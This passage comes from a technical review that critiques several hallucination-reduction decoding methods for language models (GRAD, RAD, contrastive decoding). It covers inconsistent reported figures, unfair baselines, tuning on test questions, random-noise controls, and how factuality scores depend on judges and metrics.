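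The paper's results for the third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, are inconsistent. If the model refused 25.7% of questions and hallucinated on 67.8% of the rest, it should have answered 23.9% of all questions correctly, but the paper reports 26.2%. Greedy decoding scored 25.5%, which is between those two figures, so it isn't clear whether GRAD raised or lowered the number of correct answers. Two rows for a rival method, KAPING, have the same problem.

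Only GRAD and KAPING, which puts facts from a knowledge graph in the prompt, received the 100 examples. Greedy decoding, CAD and two other contrastive methods received none. The examples come from the same dataset as the test questions. A table of 3,764 token pairs can hardly contain the answers to 1,000 questions about other topics, but it can capture what answers in this dataset usually look like. Giving greedy decoding the same examples in its prompt would test whether this explains GRAD's results.

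The CAD baseline also seems faulty. On FaithEval, a set of questions with misleading or insufficient passages, CAD and greedy decoding have identical scores in all twelve comparisons. CAD changed scores by tens of points in other tests, so it probably had nothing to contrast on FaithEval.

Nguyen and colleagues chose α by comparing results on the benchmarks and describe no separate tuning set. They used 1 for PreciseWikiQA and 0.1 for WikiQA, another set of factual questions. On Qwen2.5-3B, the choice made a large difference:

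| α | PreciseWikiQA: correct | PreciseWikiQA: wrong | WikiQA: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 19.2 | 45.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 18.6 | 43.4 | 54.3 |
| 1 | 20.2 | 41.5 | 41.9 |

At settings of 0.1 and 0.5, GRAD gave fewer wrong answers on PreciseWikiQA but also fewer correct ones, so the whole reduction came from refusals. A setting of 1 was the best of these for PreciseWikiQA, but its WikiQA score was far below greedy decoding's. With 50 examples instead of 100, GRAD's hallucination rate on PreciseWikiQA was 71.6%, higher than greedy decoding's 70.3%.

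### Retrieval-augmented Decoding

*Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) introduces RAD, which uses more context and a simple gate. RAD slides an eight-token window along 100 verified answers and stores, for each window, a numerical representation of the text and the model's logits for the next token. While generating a new answer, it looks for stored windows whose similarity to the last eight tokens exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. It averages their logits, giving more similar windows more weight, and adds half of the result to the model's own logits. If no window is similar enough, it uses the model's logits unchanged.

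The baselines were fairer than GRAD's because two of them, kNN-LM and KATE, used the same 100 examples. KATE puts the ten most similar examples in the prompt. Greedy decoding, CAD and the other contrastive methods still received no examples.

The tuning was less fair. The researchers tested RAD on TruthfulQA with several weights and with similarity thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. The scores at the chosen settings equal those in the main results, so the researchers evidently tuned RAD on the test questions. kNN-LM used an untuned weight of 0.5 and 1,024 neighbours, a large part of a store built from only 100 answers.

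RAD's gains are small. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers from 58.8% to 60.5%, or about seven more of the 417 test questions. The gains also may not come from facts in the store, because Mistral-7B's combined score on WikiQA was higher when RAD used examples from TruthfulQA (73.4) than when it used examples from WikiQA (72.9). Greedy decoding scored 71.8.

One of the paper's cases shows how this can happen. The question is when a Medicare classification called MS-DRG took effect, and greedy decoding gives October 1, 2023. After "October 1, 20", RAD retrieved a fragment of another date, "August 23, 20", whose stored logits favoured "0" as the next digit. The model then finished the year as 2008 without further help, and the judge marked it correct. The retrieved date made years beginning with "200" more likely but provided no evidence about Medicare.

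RAD also changed 37% of tokens in the quarter of decoding steps with the highest entropy, but almost none in the half with the lowest. Like an entropy gate, it therefore rarely corrects a confident error.

### Random noise as a control

Neither paper tested whether a random disturbance of the logits would work as well. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) ran this control on models that describe images. The methods it examined use CAD's formula, but the second run has a degraded input, such as a noisy image. Subtracting that run's logits is supposed to remove objects that the model mentions because of learned associations rather than the image. The table gives the percentage of captions from LLaVA-v1.5-7B that mention an object not in the image.

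| Decoding | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2% |
| Sampling without unlikely tokens | 53.4% |
| Random noise in place of the contrast | 51.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

The contrastive methods normally exclude any token less than a tenth as probable as the top token. That restriction alone helped more than combining it with the noisy-image contrast, and greedy decoding helped most.

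On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, adding one constant to every answer's score gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding. All three contrastive methods were less accurate than adding the constant. To check that their analysis could detect a real effect, Bendre and colleagues also tested an artificial correction that targeted hallucinated answers. It had an AUROC of 0.88, while the noisy-image method had 0.52, close to chance.

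The controls apply to text better than the negative result does. In CAD, only one run has the document, so the difference between the runs contains information from it. In the image methods, the degraded run still contained most of the information about which objects were present, so subtraction largely cancelled it. Random noise couldn't plausibly explain gains of tens of points on passages with substituted names, but it could explain gains of one or two points, like most of RAD's.

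GRAD gained six to ten points on FaithEval's unanswerable questions, using a table built from 100 questions of the same kind. The correct response to every one of these questions is that the passage doesn't give the answer, so a fixed bonus for that response might raise the score as much.

### When gains outweigh losses

The value of a gate depends on how often the documents are right. With Llama3-8B, routing answered 75% of correction cases correctly and lost about 67% of resistance cases, while ordinary decoding with the passage answered 59.5% correctly and lost 95.5%. The table applies these rates to two invented sets of 1,000 questions and counts gains and losses relative to a model that ignores the documents.

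| Questions | Routing | Ordinary decoding with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 150 correction cases, 50 resistance cases | 112 gained, 33 lost | 89 gained, 48 lost |
| 40 correction cases, 160 resistance cases | 30 gained, 107 lost | 24 gained, 153 lost |

Routing is better than ordinary decoding in both rows, but in the second row the model would do better without any documents. The break-even point is about 1.1 resistance cases for each correction case, where 0.75 times the number of correction cases equals 0.67 times the number of resistance cases.

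This calculation leaves out agreement cases, where routing lowered Llama3-8B's exact-match score from 91.0% to 76.8%. If 500 of the 1,000 questions were agreement cases, that would add about 71 losses and cancel most of the first row's net gain of 79. Some of those losses would be correct answers marked wrong only because they contained extra words.

### What the scores measure

Exact match gives zero to both wordy answers and useless ones. On Jiang and colleagues' question about which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B answers "Sudan" at τ = 0.75. At τ = 2, it copies a whole sentence that begins with "Sudan", which exact match marks wrong. Mistral-7B sometimes produces rows of underscores or scraps of web pages at τ = 2, and these also score zero.

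For long answers, *FActScore* (2023) measures the share of claims that a reference supports and leaves coverage to future work. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that this share falls as answers get longer, mainly because models run out of reliable facts rather than because earlier errors cause later ones. A method can therefore raise its score by stopping early, which is one reason to report claim counts alongside NEST's biography scores.

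Bang and colleagues add a second measure, the number of supported claims divided by 32, and combine the two into an F1 score (their harmonic mean). If one answer has 16 supported claims out of 20 and another has 28 out of 40, the first has the higher precision, 80% against 70%, but the second has the higher F1 score, 78% against 62%. The target of 32 is arbitrary, though, and favours long answers even when a question needs only a few facts.

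*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), from October, shows how much such scores depend on details of the scoring:

- Two scoring runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the same responses.
- Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies, for methods that write long responses.
- Checking biographies against the subject's own Wikipedia article lowered those methods' precision by about 20 points and changed their ranking.
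- Leaving out responses with no claims raised one method's precision on a set of general instructions from 10% to 78%.

The last result implies that only about 13% of that method's responses contained any claims. Neither percentage is much use without that fact.

Copying a passage raises an answer's support score even when the passage doesn't answer the question. One way to check for this is to score the passage itself as if it were the answer. If the passage scores higher than every system, the measure mostly rewards copying.

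*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of hallucination measure on outputs from 37 models. The measures agreed only weakly with each other, and most did not agree consistently with human labels. A classifier trained on dialogues scored 0.83 for agreement with people on one dialogue set but 0.49 on another, about what guessing would give. GPT-4 as a judge had the highest average score, 0.74. A measure of similarity to the source text scored Gemma models' refusals low, while GPT-4 scored them high. A gate that increases refusals could therefore look better or worse depending on the measure.

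The measured hallucination rate also depends on which model judges the responses. In the RAD tests, the rate for the same set of greedy dialogue responses from Qwen2.5-7B was 20.6% with one judge and 31.8% with another. The rankings of decoding methods on TruthfulQA were nearly the same with both judges, so rankings may be more reliable than rates. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that changing the judge altered up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA.

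Even a good judge makes enough mistakes to distort a small measured gain. Bang and colleagues found that their judge was right about correctness in 95.6% of the cases they checked. If a judge's errors are equally common for both systems, they mostly make a real difference harder to detect. If one system's style makes its wrong answers more likely to be marked correct, that alone could produce a gain of one or two points. Only the questions on which the judge marks the two systems differently affect the measured difference, so people can check for this bias by labelling those questions instead of the whole test. Labelling a random sample of the other questions would show whether the judge is missing real differences.
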